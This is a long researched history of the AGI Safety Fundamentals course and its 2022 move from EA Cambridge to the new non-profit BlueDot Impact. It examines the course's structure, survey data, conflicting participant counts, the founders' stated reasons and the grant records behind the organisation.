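# How the AGI Safety Fundamentals course left EA Cambridge and became BlueDot Impact in 2022

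## The course at EA Cambridge, 2020 to 2022: what the programme's own records show

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was an online discussion course on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and "safety" means keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe. Effective Altruism Cambridge, a group with student roots in Cambridge, UK, started the course in January 2021 and ran three rounds of it. In August 2022 the people running the course founded a separate non-profit, BlueDot Impact, and took the course with them. BlueDot Impact later shortened the course's name to AI Safety Fundamentals and added other courses. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses.

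Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. EA Cambridge's *What We Do* describes the Cambridge branch as a student group that runs talks, discussion groups and workshops. The group was also a company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, and in 2021 it ran programmes that reached well beyond the university. One was a summer research fellowship on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *May-August 2021*, a report by Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) on their fund's grants, records that ten fellows spent eight weeks on it that year. Another programme was an eight-week course on alternative proteins (substitutes for conventional animal products), which the organisers developed with the Good Food Institute, according to Future of Protein Production's *Cambridge University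 Alt Protein Society*. The protein course copied the AGISF model, and by late 2021 EA Cambridge was also developing courses on climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security.

### A reading group that newcomers left

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group, where people met to talk about a paper or blog post they had read. Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, was running a group of this kind. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas and learned little themselves. Nobody had settled whether attendees needed a technical background, and even the regulars had large and fairly random gaps in their knowledge.

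Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo in November 2020. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and was by then a PhD student at Cambridge, working on the foundations of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. He offered to write a curriculum that introduced people to the field in a sensible order. BlueDot Impact now traces its origin to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" in 2021. That account has the right place but omits that the course was created because a reading group had failed to achieve its purpose.

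The problem also existed outside Cambridge. People who had read a popular book on AI risk and wanted to learn more were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. Beginners who turned to the forum had to work out for themselves which posts were important and which were half-baked. Talking to researchers took up the researchers' time and favoured people bold enough to ask. Erwan compared the situation to a physicist telling everyone how exciting quantum physics is when no university teaches it.

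Ngo wrote little new material for the course and mostly selected and ordered existing texts, a choice that may have mattered. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to build an online AI safety course with its own teaching material and had folded. Its founder looked at AGISF in November 2021 and concluded that the difference lay less in money or seniority than in AGISF's use of existing texts. Ngo said he worked this way partly because he had no time to write much and partly because he was copying the format of the reading programmes that EA groups already ran at universities.

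### Three rounds

The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world signed up, and Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The organisers used the round to test the curriculum and to train the participants, who they hoped would lead discussions in later rounds. Ngo then revised the readings heavily.

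Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 but received more than 250, which he attributed partly to pandemic lockdowns. He accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators with some prior knowledge of AI safety to lead the discussion groups. Five facilitators took two groups each, making 33 groups, or cohorts, of about five participants.

The old reading group had made the mistake of putting beginners and experts together. To avoid repeating it, the organisers formed cohorts by ranking everyone on their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, then dividing the ranking into blocks of fifteen participants and three facilitators. For each block, a volunteer's scheduling program looked for three weekly times that would suit three groups of five.

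From mid-July, each cohort met online once a week for seven weeks. Each meeting lasted an hour and a half and followed about two hours of reading. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on an independent capstone project about a subject they chose. Five talks by researchers drew around 30 people each, and two social events drew about ten. Erwan ran most of this without a proper team.

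The later rounds kept the same structure. Ngo's curriculum at the end of 2022 had groups of four to six people and eight weeks of readings, the first week being an optional introduction to machine learning. Roughly the first half covered reasons to worry about AI. Participants read that designers often reward a system for something that only approximates what they want, that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, and that almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to seek power. The second half presented proposed remedies, such as training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and studying what goes on inside a neural network. The course was an orientation and did not teach programming or the other technical skills needed for research.

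The third round began in January 2022 with two tracks. The summer round had offered would-be policy specialists only a short substitute for the last three weeks. For the new round, organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a student-linked group in California, had worked with Ngo on a full governance curriculum. *AI Governance Course* announced it as an eleven-week programme with its own readings and capstone project. EA Cambridge expected a shortage of facilitators and began offering them £800 each, but it still ran short, and the organisers sent last-minute messages to people they knew. By then Bernardi had joined Erwan. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, he recalled that he had meant to run the course alongside his own research, but that it soon became his main occupation (Bernardi, 2023).

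### What the summer 2021 survey can show

The organisers published a long retrospective of the second round, including a list of their own mistakes. Around 120 of the 168 participants (71%) came to at least three quarters of their discussions. That is good attendance for an unpaid online course for which the organisers mentioned no credit or certificate. It is also the firmest evidence in the retrospective, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the course.

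The rest comes mostly from a feedback form, which 83 participants (49%) had filled in by mid-November 2021. On average, they rated their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68.0%, and their likelihood before the course at 57.5%. Erwan reported this as a 10% increase (strictly, 10.5 percentage points).

Both numbers come from the same form, which participants filled in after the course. Erwan chose not to take the "before" figure from the application forms because applicants who want a place have a reason to exaggerate their commitment. That is a fair worry, but his method makes the 57.5% depend on participants' memories. They had just put in nearly five hours a week and were answering the people who had organised the course. Anyone who felt it had been worthwhile could easily have remembered being less committed beforehand than they really were.

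The published figure also leaves out the 85 people who did not reply. Some 48 participants had missed more than a quarter of their sessions, and probably few of them filled in the form. If none of the 85 had changed their plans, the average shift across all 168 would be 5.2 points, half the published figure. It would be smaller still if some had lost interest in the field, and one respondent did report becoming more certain that AI safety was not the right career. There was also no comparison group of similar people who had not taken the course, so even a perfect response rate would not have shown how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

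The career figures support only the fairly narrow conclusion that people who mostly leaned towards AI safety already, and who cared enough about the course to answer, felt it had moved them somewhat further. The same caution applies to their view that the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

The facilitators' estimates offer a partial check, since they were judging other people. On average, they thought 1.5 members of each cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. But only 15 of the 28 facilitators replied, and they could not easily distinguish participants the course had persuaded from those who had already decided before it began.

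The form is more useful as a guide to which parts of the course worked, because the same people were rating all of them:

| Part of the course | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Facilitator | 8.41 |
| Discussions | 7.80 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 |
| Readings | 7.48 |
| Capstone project | 6.55 |
| Exercises | 5.74 |

Participants rated the facilitator and the discussions above the readings, which were free online. Most of the low ratings for the capstone came from people who had not finished one. Facilitators rarely asked about the exercises, so participants skipped them and rated them poorly.

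None of this measures how much participants learned. The organisers set no test, and participants often reported that they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, the distinction between a system that learns the wrong goal and a designer who specifies the wrong one, which is close to the centre of the curriculum. Some may have enjoyed the course and recommended it to friends without understanding this distinction well, but the survey doesn't show how common this was.

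### How many people took part

The published participant counts for the three rounds do not agree. Most of the disagreement comes from *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, a job advertisement that Bernardi posted in August 2022 under the name Jamie B. He wrote that the course "went from 15->230->520 participants" to show how fast it was growing. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), published by BlueDot Impact, gives separate figures for the alignment track of the early 2022 round. The organisation's current history page gives a different number again.

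| Round | Count | Who gave it | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2021 | 10 | Organisers, 2021 | Participants |
| | 15 | Bernardi, 2022 | Unclear |
| Summer 2021 | 258 or 268 | Organisers, 2021 | Applicants |
| | 168 | Organisers, 2021 | People accepted |
| | 230 | Bernardi, 2022 | Applicants |
| Early 2022 | 450 | BlueDot Impact, 2024 | Applications, alignment track |
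| | 342 | BlueDot Impact, 2024 | Offers of a place, alignment track |
| | 650 | Bernardi, 2022 | Applicants, both tracks |
| | 520 | Bernardi, 2022 | People accepted, both tracks |
| | 400 | BlueDot Impact, present day | Unclear |

The figures 258 and 268 come from the same retrospective, and one of them is presumably an error. The figure of 230 is too high for participants, since only about 200 people took part that summer, including facilitators. Bernardi later gave 230 as the number of applicants, so it is probably an applicant count that was remembered as too low and mistakenly listed as a participant count.

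The figure of 520 is harder to interpret. A second remark in the advertisement suggests that it counts people admitted, though it could be another count of applicants. Bernardi wrote that 650 people had already registered interest in the next round, as many as had eventually applied to "round 2". Fewer than 270 people applied in summer 2021, so he can hardly have meant that round. He more likely meant early 2022, the second round open to the public, which BlueDot Impact also calls the "second iteration". On this reading, 650 people applied across the two tracks and 520 got in. Subtracting the alignment figures leaves about 200 applicants and 178 places for governance, a high but plausible acceptance rate. This reading is an inference, and a surviving admissions spreadsheet could disprove it.

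Either figure supports the claim of rapid growth. Between summer 2021 and early 2022, applications rose about two and a half times if the 650 is right, and places roughly tripled if the 520 is.

BlueDot Impact lists two events under 2022, its founding and then the launch of "our first AI safety course with 400 participants". The only AGISF round in 2022 was the third, which EA Cambridge ran early in the year, months before BlueDot Impact existed. The 400 may be a loose rounding of the 342 offers, or a mix-up with the second round of the alternative protein course, for which Bernardi gave the same figure in 2022.

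The early 2022 round seems to have no retrospective like the one for summer 2021, and one could not now be written in the same detail. Facilitators were supposed to report attendance on a form after each session, but they mostly ignored it. BlueDot Impact admitted in 2024 that the organisers "had no idea" who was turning up or doing the reading. The figure of 342 is therefore a count of offers, and it is unknown how many of those people finished the course.

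## The founding of BlueDot Impact: what its founders said then and later

Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact. Erwan had been executive director of EA Cambridge and had put together the early versions of its courses. He also advised the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a local project with a research fellowship, on biosecurity (preventing or containing dangerous disease outbreaks). The profile page *Dewi Erwan* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as the current chief executive of BlueDot Impact.

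Bernardi told his college magazine that he finished a physics degree in 2019 and spent two years as an engineer at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up, writing software that recognised sounds such as breaking glass and barking dogs. During the pandemic he also worked part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They designed a learning algorithm that assumes the worst case and requests human help when it predicts that an action might do harm. He applied for a grant to continue this work full-time, left the company and hoped to go on to a PhD. Erwan needed someone to take charge of the AI course. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and thought newcomers needed a faster way to enter it.

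Less is publicly recorded about Saunter. He entered St John's College in 2017, two years after Bernardi, and a photograph in the magazine shows them on a plane to San Francisco to meet people leading work on alternative proteins and AI. The founders described themselves as the team mainly responsible for both the AI course and the protein course, so Saunter may well have come from the protein course, but this is a guess.

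### The order of events

Bernardi dates the founding to August 2022. Planning started earlier, since Open Philanthropy, which became the main early funder, dates its first support to June. Erwan had been thinking about names since summer 2021, during the second round of AGISF.

He may have wanted the new name only for courses that EA Cambridge would keep running. In late 2021 he was still proposing to solve the staffing problem with a team of EA Cambridge members, facilitators and past participants, and he wrote nothing about leaving. The decision to separate therefore probably came in the first half of 2022.

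On 26 August Bernardi advertised for a contractor to work on the course software. He referred only to "our programmes" and did not name EA Cambridge or BlueDot Impact, possibly because Erwan was still discussing the new name with another organisation that already used "BlueDot".

BlueDot Impact announced itself on effective altruism's main online forum some time between September and mid-December. In a reply under the announcement, Erwan mentioned talks held in "August and September of this year", and replies usually follow a post within days. The announcement probably came before 13 December, when Bernardi opened applications for the next alignment course, according to the dated list of posts on the EA Forum (2022). It only invited readers to register their interest, which would have been odd once they could apply. A podcast had already introduced Erwan as a co-founder of BlueDot Impact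 on 30 November, so October or November seems most likely.

The collapse of FTX can't have caused the split, because the founders had set up their organisation three months earlier. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. News of his arrest reached the forum the night before Bernardi's call for applications. Many people then had reasons to keep their distance from the movement, so the scandal could still have affected how the founders told the story afterwards.

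Another Cambridge project, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, also produced a new organisation that year. The spin-off, ERA, was announced on the forum on the same day, 13 December. This is weak evidence that BlueDot Impact's separation was ordinary growth rather than the result of a quarrel.

### The reasons the founders gave

The only reason the announcement gives for the separation is that the team wanted to "focus solely on the courses". Erwan's earlier writing offers a good deal of support for this. He once described his organisation as having full-time staff for several causes, including AI safety, so its director had plenty to do besides arranging seminars.

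Erwan put the lack of a proper team at the top of his list of mistakes from the summer 2021 round, and thought a team would have softened many of the others. Participants who could not make a session had to message him personally. He did not properly publicise the details of the capstone project until about week six, and a talk on how to plan useful research came near the end of the project period because he had kept putting off organising it.

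The work the founders said they had done over "the last few months" also addressed complaints from 2021. Participants that summer had wanted more contact with each other, but the free version of the app that paired them for conversations could handle only 24 of the roughly 200 people on the programme. The paid version cost $479 a month, which Erwan was reluctant to pay. Participants had also asked for help with what to do next. By the time of the announcement, the founders were building their own networking system, collecting opportunities for graduates, consulting teaching specialists and forming a permanent team. They probably meant it when they said they wanted to focus, since they were now working on problems that Erwan had made public a year earlier.

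But this reason is incomplete, because Erwan could have handed over the directorship and run the courses as a department of EA Cambridge. A separate organisation can also have its own board and its own relations with funders, and people can take a course on proteins without feeling that they are joining a social movement. Any of these advantages might have mattered, but the founders did not mention them in the announcement.

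A year later Bernardi emphasized demand instead. The team had seen demand for the courses "grow sharply", he wrote, and decided to found BlueDot Impact "off the back of that demand". The 650 registrations in his August 2022 advertisement had already shown it, and the founders wrote in the announcement that the level of interest excited them. In 2023 he added the claim that demand had caused the founding. The two reasons are compatible, because more applicants turned a side project into a full-time job, which needed people without other duties.

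Erwan's interviews weakly support the same conclusion. The hosts' summary of Hear This Idea's podcast *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (30 November 2022) lists "Setting up BlueDot Impact and scaling pilot programmes" as the first topic. The word "pilot" suggests that by then Erwan or his hosts regarded the Cambridge rounds as trials for something bigger. The hosts also linked to Minerva University, which teaches through small online seminars, and Erwan recommended *Good to Great*, a business book about how ordinary companies become outstanding.

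On 20 October 2026 BlueDot published a conversation of more than two and a half hours between Erwan and Ben Lukszys about Erwan's career and how the organisation was built. The introduction opens with an estimate that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, and the title presents talent as the bottleneck for AI safety. A shortage of talent is a reason to run large courses, but not a reason to run them outside EA Cambridge.

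Later accounts tend to leave out EA Cambridge. Bernardi's magazine article mentions neither the group nor effective altruism. Pour's notes for the September 2023 podcast *Getting started in AI safety & alignment w/ Jamie Bernardi* go straight from Bernardi's work as an engineer to his co-founding of BlueDot Impact. In its profile on the jobs site Impactpool, BlueDot Impact writes that "a handful of us at Cambridge" had reading groups, which "evolved into the BlueDot courses". This account does not mention that another organisation had run the first three rounds.

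EA Cambridge seems never to have published its own account of the separation. Erwan, its former director, knew both sides of it, but he was one of the people who left. There is no public record of what those who stayed thought about losing the group's best-known programme.

### How much work a round took

*AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, the advertisement of 26 August, contains the best evidence that the courses had outgrown a part-time team. In it, Bernardi wrote that the software had been "a major factor" in stopping the team from running the course more often and at scale.

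In the system he described, a database held the participants' details, and automations passed information from it to the team's chat and calendar tools. A script that was not connected to the database sorted people by background. Participants entered their free hours in a small web application. Another program then took about 50 people of similar background and looked for groups of roughly six participants and a facilitator who could meet at the same time. The engineer who had helped build the system was leaving.

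It was still an improvement on summer 2021, when the scheduling website had offered participants in India one hour of the day to choose from instead of twenty-four, and Erwan had to enter their availability by hand. But it left a lot to do. According to Bernardi, grouping the cohorts took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a programme:

80 hours × 2 to 3 weeks = 160 to 240 hours a round

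If that was for about 500 people, the number he used elsewhere in the same passage, it comes to between 19 and 29 minutes per participant before discussions began. Moving people who could not attend their usual session took another 5 to 10 hours a week, or 40 to 80 hours over eight weeks of meetings. Scheduling therefore took 200 to 320 hours in total, or five to eight 40-hour weeks for one person. With about three launches a year, as Bernardi expected, it would take 600 to 960 hours, roughly a third to a half of a full-time job.

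These figures exclude reading applications, finding facilitators, arranging speakers and revising the curriculum. But they are round numbers from someone trying to persuade an engineer that the job mattered, and nobody appears to have recorded the hours. Even large errors would not change the conclusion that the work could no longer be done alongside another job.

As a remedy, Bernardi offered $50 an hour and suggested a retainer of 20 to 40 hours a month for about six months, which would cost $6,000 to $12,000. Grouping a single round by hand would cost $8,000 to $12,000 at the same rate. He also hoped to hire a full-time head of software and replace the patchwork with one platform.

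The workload explains why the courses needed permanent staff and better software. It is a weaker explanation for why they needed a new organisation, because EA Cambridge could also have hired an engineer.

### Objections to a larger course

Some people in the field had not wanted the course. Bernardi later recalled two criticisms from its early days but did not name the critics.

Some people thought that anyone serious could learn from the source texts on their own. Many of those already working in AI safety had done so, and the effort may have been a useful filter. Bernardi conceded that a person willing to work through the material from first principles was likely to make a good researcher, and that teaching large numbers of people made little sense when graduates had few places to go next.

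He answered that even very able people lose a lot of time when they have to design their own curriculum, and may never find the most important texts if nobody points them out. He added that a field eventually needs a larger workforce, and that a public reading list lets outsiders see what is missing and criticise it.

The summer 2021 survey offers some support for the point about missed texts. Before the programme, the facilitators who replied had read an average of 68% of the core readings and 38% of the further readings. Barely half of the facilitators replied, so the averages are rough. Still, people who knew enough to lead a discussion had missed about a third of what Ngo considered essential. A critic could answer that they had evidently managed without it, and that Ngo's selection doesn't determine what a researcher needs to know.

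The other criticism was that the course might do harm. Telling more people that AGI was powerful and within reach could inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi took this seriously, but replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety and were not merely curious about what AGI could do. He added that AGI was constantly in the news after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a course could draw little extra attention to it.

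The second reply is strong for 2023 but doesn't apply to August 2022, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. When the founders decided to expand, they had only the first reply, which relies on what applicants wrote to get a place. Erwan himself had not trusted that as a measure of career plans. A sincere interest in safety also doesn't determine where someone ends up working. In the August advertisement, Bernardi listed engineering jobs at leading software and machine learning companies among the achievements of former participants. The critics were worried that such jobs might speed up AI without making it safer. Bernardi accepted that he had not satisfied everyone and thought the benefits justified the risk.

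In late 2021 Erwan, one of the organisers, listed as an open question whether to "go big" or concentrate on the applicants most likely to contribute to research. He wondered whether the organisers could identify those people accurately, and whether having a thousand or more people a year understand the arguments for AI safety might bring other benefits. He also considered a separate programme that would weigh the arguments for and against working on AI safety, instead of mainly introducing the arguments in favour.

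By August 2022 the team was planning for rounds of 500 people or more, so in practice it had chosen to run a large course. The founders do not seem to have published an argument for that choice. Bernardi later wrote that the course saved time for the few people in an excellent position to contribute straight away, a benefit that a small, selective course could provide. But he also wrote that the field needed numbers, which is an argument for a large course.

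The better argument for a large intake is probably Erwan's doubt about selection. In summer 2021 the application form asked vague, open questions. Some applicants wrote at length and others wrote a single sentence, and Erwan believed the organisers had probably turned away good people just because their answers were short. If organisers can't tell in advance who will contribute, it makes sense to admit more people, depending on the resources each extra place requires. This is why scheduling software mattered so much. But the team wrote a more explicit application form after that summer, and if it worked, the case for a large intake became weaker.

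### The other BlueDot

Of the six comments on the announcement, two were congratulations and four were about the name. Nobody argued about the size of the course or the break with EA Cambridge.

A reader asked why the founders had chosen "BlueDot" when another biosecurity project already used that name. Erwan replied that he did not expect serious confusion. The team had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity, the two organisations' branding was very different, and the public knew the websites for individual courses better than the parent organisation. People the team had surveyed overwhelmingly preferred the name. The team had also talked to the other BlueDot in August and September and "ultimately decided to move forward".

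Another reader asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy about the shared name, or had objected and lost. Nobody answered in the thread. A third commenter, who had both BlueDots in their biosecurity network, was "a little annoyed".

The objection was stronger than Erwan acknowledged. On 30 November Hear This Idea listed a BlueDot Impact course on global catastrophic biological risks as "coming soon", so the new organisation was about to start teaching in the other organisation's field. Erwan had also promised, as a safeguard, that the team would always say "BlueDot Impact" and never just "BlueDot". That promise had lapsed by September 2026, when he wrote a post for the organisation's blog titled "What we're building at BlueDot". He followed it in October with "BlueDot's Principles".

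## Who paid: what the grant records show

Before the separation, the money for the courses went to EA Cambridge, and a good part of it came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity later renamed Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) ("Effective Ventures"). The charity was the legal home of several of the movement's main projects, including EA Funds, which collects donations and gives them out as grants. Its EA Infrastructure Fund gave EA Cambridge $200,000 in October 2021 for community- and field-building (bringing people, skills and institutions into a young field), and its Animal Welfare Fund gave $130,000 in January 2022 for alternative protein work.

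Those two grants were worth about £240,000 at the time. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* lists £914,426 in grants to Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC that year. The total is large enough to include both grants, but it isn't broken down by purpose, so it doesn't confirm either. It presumably also includes £500,000 that the charity granted in April 2022 and the Cambridge company later paid back. If it includes all three, roughly £170,000 has no known purpose.

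It is also unclear how much of this paid for AGISF, but facilitator pay can be estimated. EA Cambridge offered facilitators £800 each for the early 2022 round. If 520 people took part in groups of five or six, each with its own paid facilitator, the total was between £70,000 and £83,000.

The funding for the first two rounds is harder to trace. The company was incorporated on 30 September 2021, according to the Companies House *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, which lists it under the name it took in May 2024. The weekly discussions of the summer round were over by then, so somebody else must have held any money there was. It was probably not much, since Erwan had hesitated over an app that cost $479 a month.

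### The founding grant

The first grant listed under BlueDot Impact's name is far larger, at $2,009,000. Good Ventures lists it as general support, which BlueDot Impact could spend on any of its work. Good Ventures is Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Its entry for BlueDot Impact's next grant dates this one to June 2022.

June is two months before the founding date Bernardi gives. Taken at face value, the dates mean that Open Philanthropy agreed to fund a new organisation before it existed. The founders would then have decided to leave by the spring, since a funder needs time to assess a two-million-dollar request.

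But a database entry can't settle this, because somebody may have entered the grantee's name later. In the comments under *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, Erwan wrote that the team was still discussing the name with the other BlueDot in August and September. Open Philanthropy also revises its entries, as it did with the amount of a later grant to BlueDot Impact. So the original grantee could have been EA Cambridge, and the original plan to expand the courses without moving them.

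EA Cambridge received £500,000 in April 2022 and repaid it some time after June. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* explains that the grant's terms required the company to return the money once it had found funding elsewhere. The founding grant is the only known award of about the right size and date to be that other funding. If it was, Open Philanthropy probably paid the Cambridge company first. However, the report does not name the other funder, and EA Cambridge may have had donors who do not appear in public records.

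Whichever name was on the original paperwork, Open Philanthropy had probably committed about £1.6 million to the team by June, before BlueDot Impact existed. The founders could therefore plan their departure knowing they could pay for it.

### Who held the money

BlueDot Impact was founded in August 2022 but did not become a legal body until 27 June 2023, the incorporation date given in the Companies House *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. The company is limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. Many British non-profits take this form, but it does not make a company a charity, and the company register doesn't establish whether BlueDot Impact Ltd is one.

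BlueDot Impact became a project of Effective Ventures, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that holds a project's money in a separate fund and takes legal responsibility for the project, while the project's own leaders run it from day to day. The team had moved from a local effective altruism group to the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service.

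BlueDot most likely joined Effective Ventures between July 2022 and June 2023, but the date is not certain. The trustees wrote in their 2023 report that it joined during "FY22", the year that ended in June 2022. This is probably a slip. They finished their report for that earlier year after July 2023, when they certainly knew about BlueDot, yet they listed three smaller projects that had recently joined and left BlueDot out. The BlueDot fund also had no opening balance on 1 July 2022, so Effective Ventures was probably not holding the founding grant in June 2022.

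The fund was surprisingly small:

| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £499,682 | £417,233 | £82,449 |
| 2024 | £481,481 | £539,487 | £24,443 |

Total income over the two years was £981,163. By July 2023 Open Philanthropy had awarded BlueDot about £3.1 million, including the founding grant, so less than a third of that money appears in these accounts.

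The most likely explanation is that the Cambridge company held much of the founding grant and BlueDot Impact Ltd received much of the later money. BlueDot Impact Ltd was weeks old when Open Philanthropy made a grant of £1,220,321 in July 2023. Readers can test the first half of this guess against the Cambridge company's accounts for the year to September 2022, filed with Companies House in July 2023, because £1.6 million would stand out on the balance sheet of a small local group. The second half is weaker. Several projects at Effective Ventures had negative income in the year to June 2024, so the charity's income figures may be net of money it passed on or had to reverse.

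The law may also have influenced the choice of Effective Ventures. A community interest company (CIC) is a British company form for social purposes, and it cannot freely give away its assets. It can transfer them to a charity much more easily than to an ordinary company. If EA Cambridge had money or property to hand over with the courses, Effective Ventures would have been a convenient recipient. None of the founders seems to have given this as a reason.

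BlueDot Impact completed its exit from Effective Ventures on 29 February 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. The charity's trustees had decided in November 2023 to make all its projects independent organisations and eventually close the charity. BlueDot's company was by then more than four months old, so somebody had prepared for independence before the decision. The same month, according to its Companies House filings, the company appointed Joshua Axford as its secretary. He had held the same post at Effective Ventures until February 2023.

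FTX may have influenced this second departure more than the first. The FTX Foundation had been one of Effective Ventures' donors, and in December 2022 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures. The Commission closed the inquiry in May 2024 and found that the trustees had met their legal duties. Until then, any project inside the charity had an obvious reason to want to become a separate legal entity.

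### The later grants and the $71 million

Open Philanthropy made four more grants to BlueDot Impact between 2023 and 2025, all for general support.

| Date | Amount as first published | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | $2,009,000 |
| June 2023 | £300,000 | $388,890 |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 | about $1.58 million |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 over two years | $4,977,548, later $2,468,511 |
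| June 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | $25,649,888 |
| Total | | about $34.6 million, later $32.1 million |

The dollar value for July 2023 is an estimate at the exchange rate that Open Philanthropy used for the June grant.

Open Philanthropy first published the August 2024 grant to BlueDot Impact at £3,867,018. Good Ventures' entry for the same grant now lists $2,468,511, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025 but no explanation. The new figure is 49.6% of the old one, about what would remain if the funder had cancelled the second of the two years. The funder may have done this because a larger grant was already under discussion.

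That larger grant came four months later. Good Ventures lists it at $25,649,888 over three years, or about $8.5 million a year. In its last eight months at Effective Ventures, BlueDot had been spending at a rate of about $1 million a year there, although its own company may have been spending too.

BlueDot Impact puts its total funding at $71 million, more than twice the sum of these grants, but does not name its funders beside the figure. It reports raising $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. These amounts almost exactly match Open Philanthropy's two grants, which leaves little room for any other large donor in those years. The grants of 2022 and 2023 add about $4 million, leaving some $37 million unexplained. Most of that probably arrived in 2026, since the project is unlikely to have raised so much before 2024 when its main known fund spent less than £1 million up to its exit from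 Effective Ventures.

No public grant record seems to account for this money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the obvious candidate for its source because it had provided nearly all the known funding until then, but a new donor would fit the records just as well.

The $71 million "raised" also doesn't measure what BlueDot has received or can spend on courses. It probably includes instalments of the 2025 grant that are not yet due. BlueDot still gives its 2024 total as $5 million, so it may be counting the half of that year's grant that the funder later removed. BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to others.

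### One funder

BlueDot Impact became independent of EA Cambridge in 2022 and of Effective Ventures in February 2024, in the sense that neither could direct its work after that. Its independence from Open Philanthropy is more doubtful, because its courses are free and there is no sign of another donor before 2026 who could have kept them going at the same size.

Open Philanthropy left the founders a lot of freedom. General support doesn't tie an organisation to one course or curriculum, and a three-year grant means it doesn't have to please its funder every few months. No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy told BlueDot what to teach.

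A sole funder can still have influence without giving instructions, because the people who depend on it have reason to propose work it is likely to keep funding. In 2023, Open Philanthropy described BlueDot as running courses to help people "increase the impact of their careers", a purpose broad enough to include alternative proteins. By 2025, it described BlueDot as building a workforce for "transformative AI". The grant entries don't show whether BlueDot narrowed its mission for its own reasons and the funder repeated the new wording, or whether BlueDot made the change with the available funding in mind.

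Joining Effective Ventures did little to spread BlueDot's funding risk. Open Philanthropy provided £39.0 million of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s £62.0 million income in the year to June 2023, or 63%. Claire Zabel, a programme director at Open Philanthropy, was a trustee of Effective Ventures throughout BlueDot's time there. The charity disclosed that Zabel had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about the charity's projects, but did not list the projects. BlueDot's host and its funder were therefore not fully separate, though this is not evidence of anything improper.

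Staying at EA Cambridge would not have avoided the problem either. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge group £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme that pairs students with research supervisors. The grant probably came after the separation, since its entry has the same wording as the entry for BlueDot's June 2023 grant, which differs from that of the founding grant. Leaving gave the founders their own relationship with a funder that was willing to support both groups.

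It is unclear how much BlueDot still depends on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, because the source of $37 million is unknown. The funder's share of everything BlueDot has raised is a little under half if that money came from other donors, and close to 100% if it came from Coefficient Giving.

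## The course after the separation: what course documents and alumni follow-ups show

The first round under BlueDot Impact's name was almost the same course as the one the team had run at EA Cambridge. It ran from February to April 2023 with the same organisers and a curriculum by Richard Ngo, who by then worked on governance at OpenAI. Participants did eight weeks of reading and online discussion, then a four-week project, at about four hours a week.

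Mitchell Reynolds took the course in 2021, before the separation. The organisers offered him paid work leading one cohort in 2022 and another in 2023, after the separation. His notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, follow Ngo's order of topics from the definition of AGI to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In the last week, his cohort could choose between governance and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. They chose agent foundations, although he preferred governance.

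### Which improvements arrived

*Announcing BlueDot Impact* listed a more formal and open way of designing the course, along with the teaching advice, the networking system and the collection of opportunities. Course documents confirm little of this for the February round. In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact wrote that the course was still a static web page at the start of the year. As in 2022, the team did not know who was doing the readings and had only patchy reports of attendance. Moving one person to another cohort by hand took five to ten minutes. BlueDot Impact called the February projects "totally unstructured and not helpful", a harsher judgment than any participants had made about the capstone in 2021.

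BlueDot had some reason to exaggerate, because this was the "before" in a before-and-after comparison. But it was also admitting serious faults in its first course only months after announcing improvements, so the description is probably fair.

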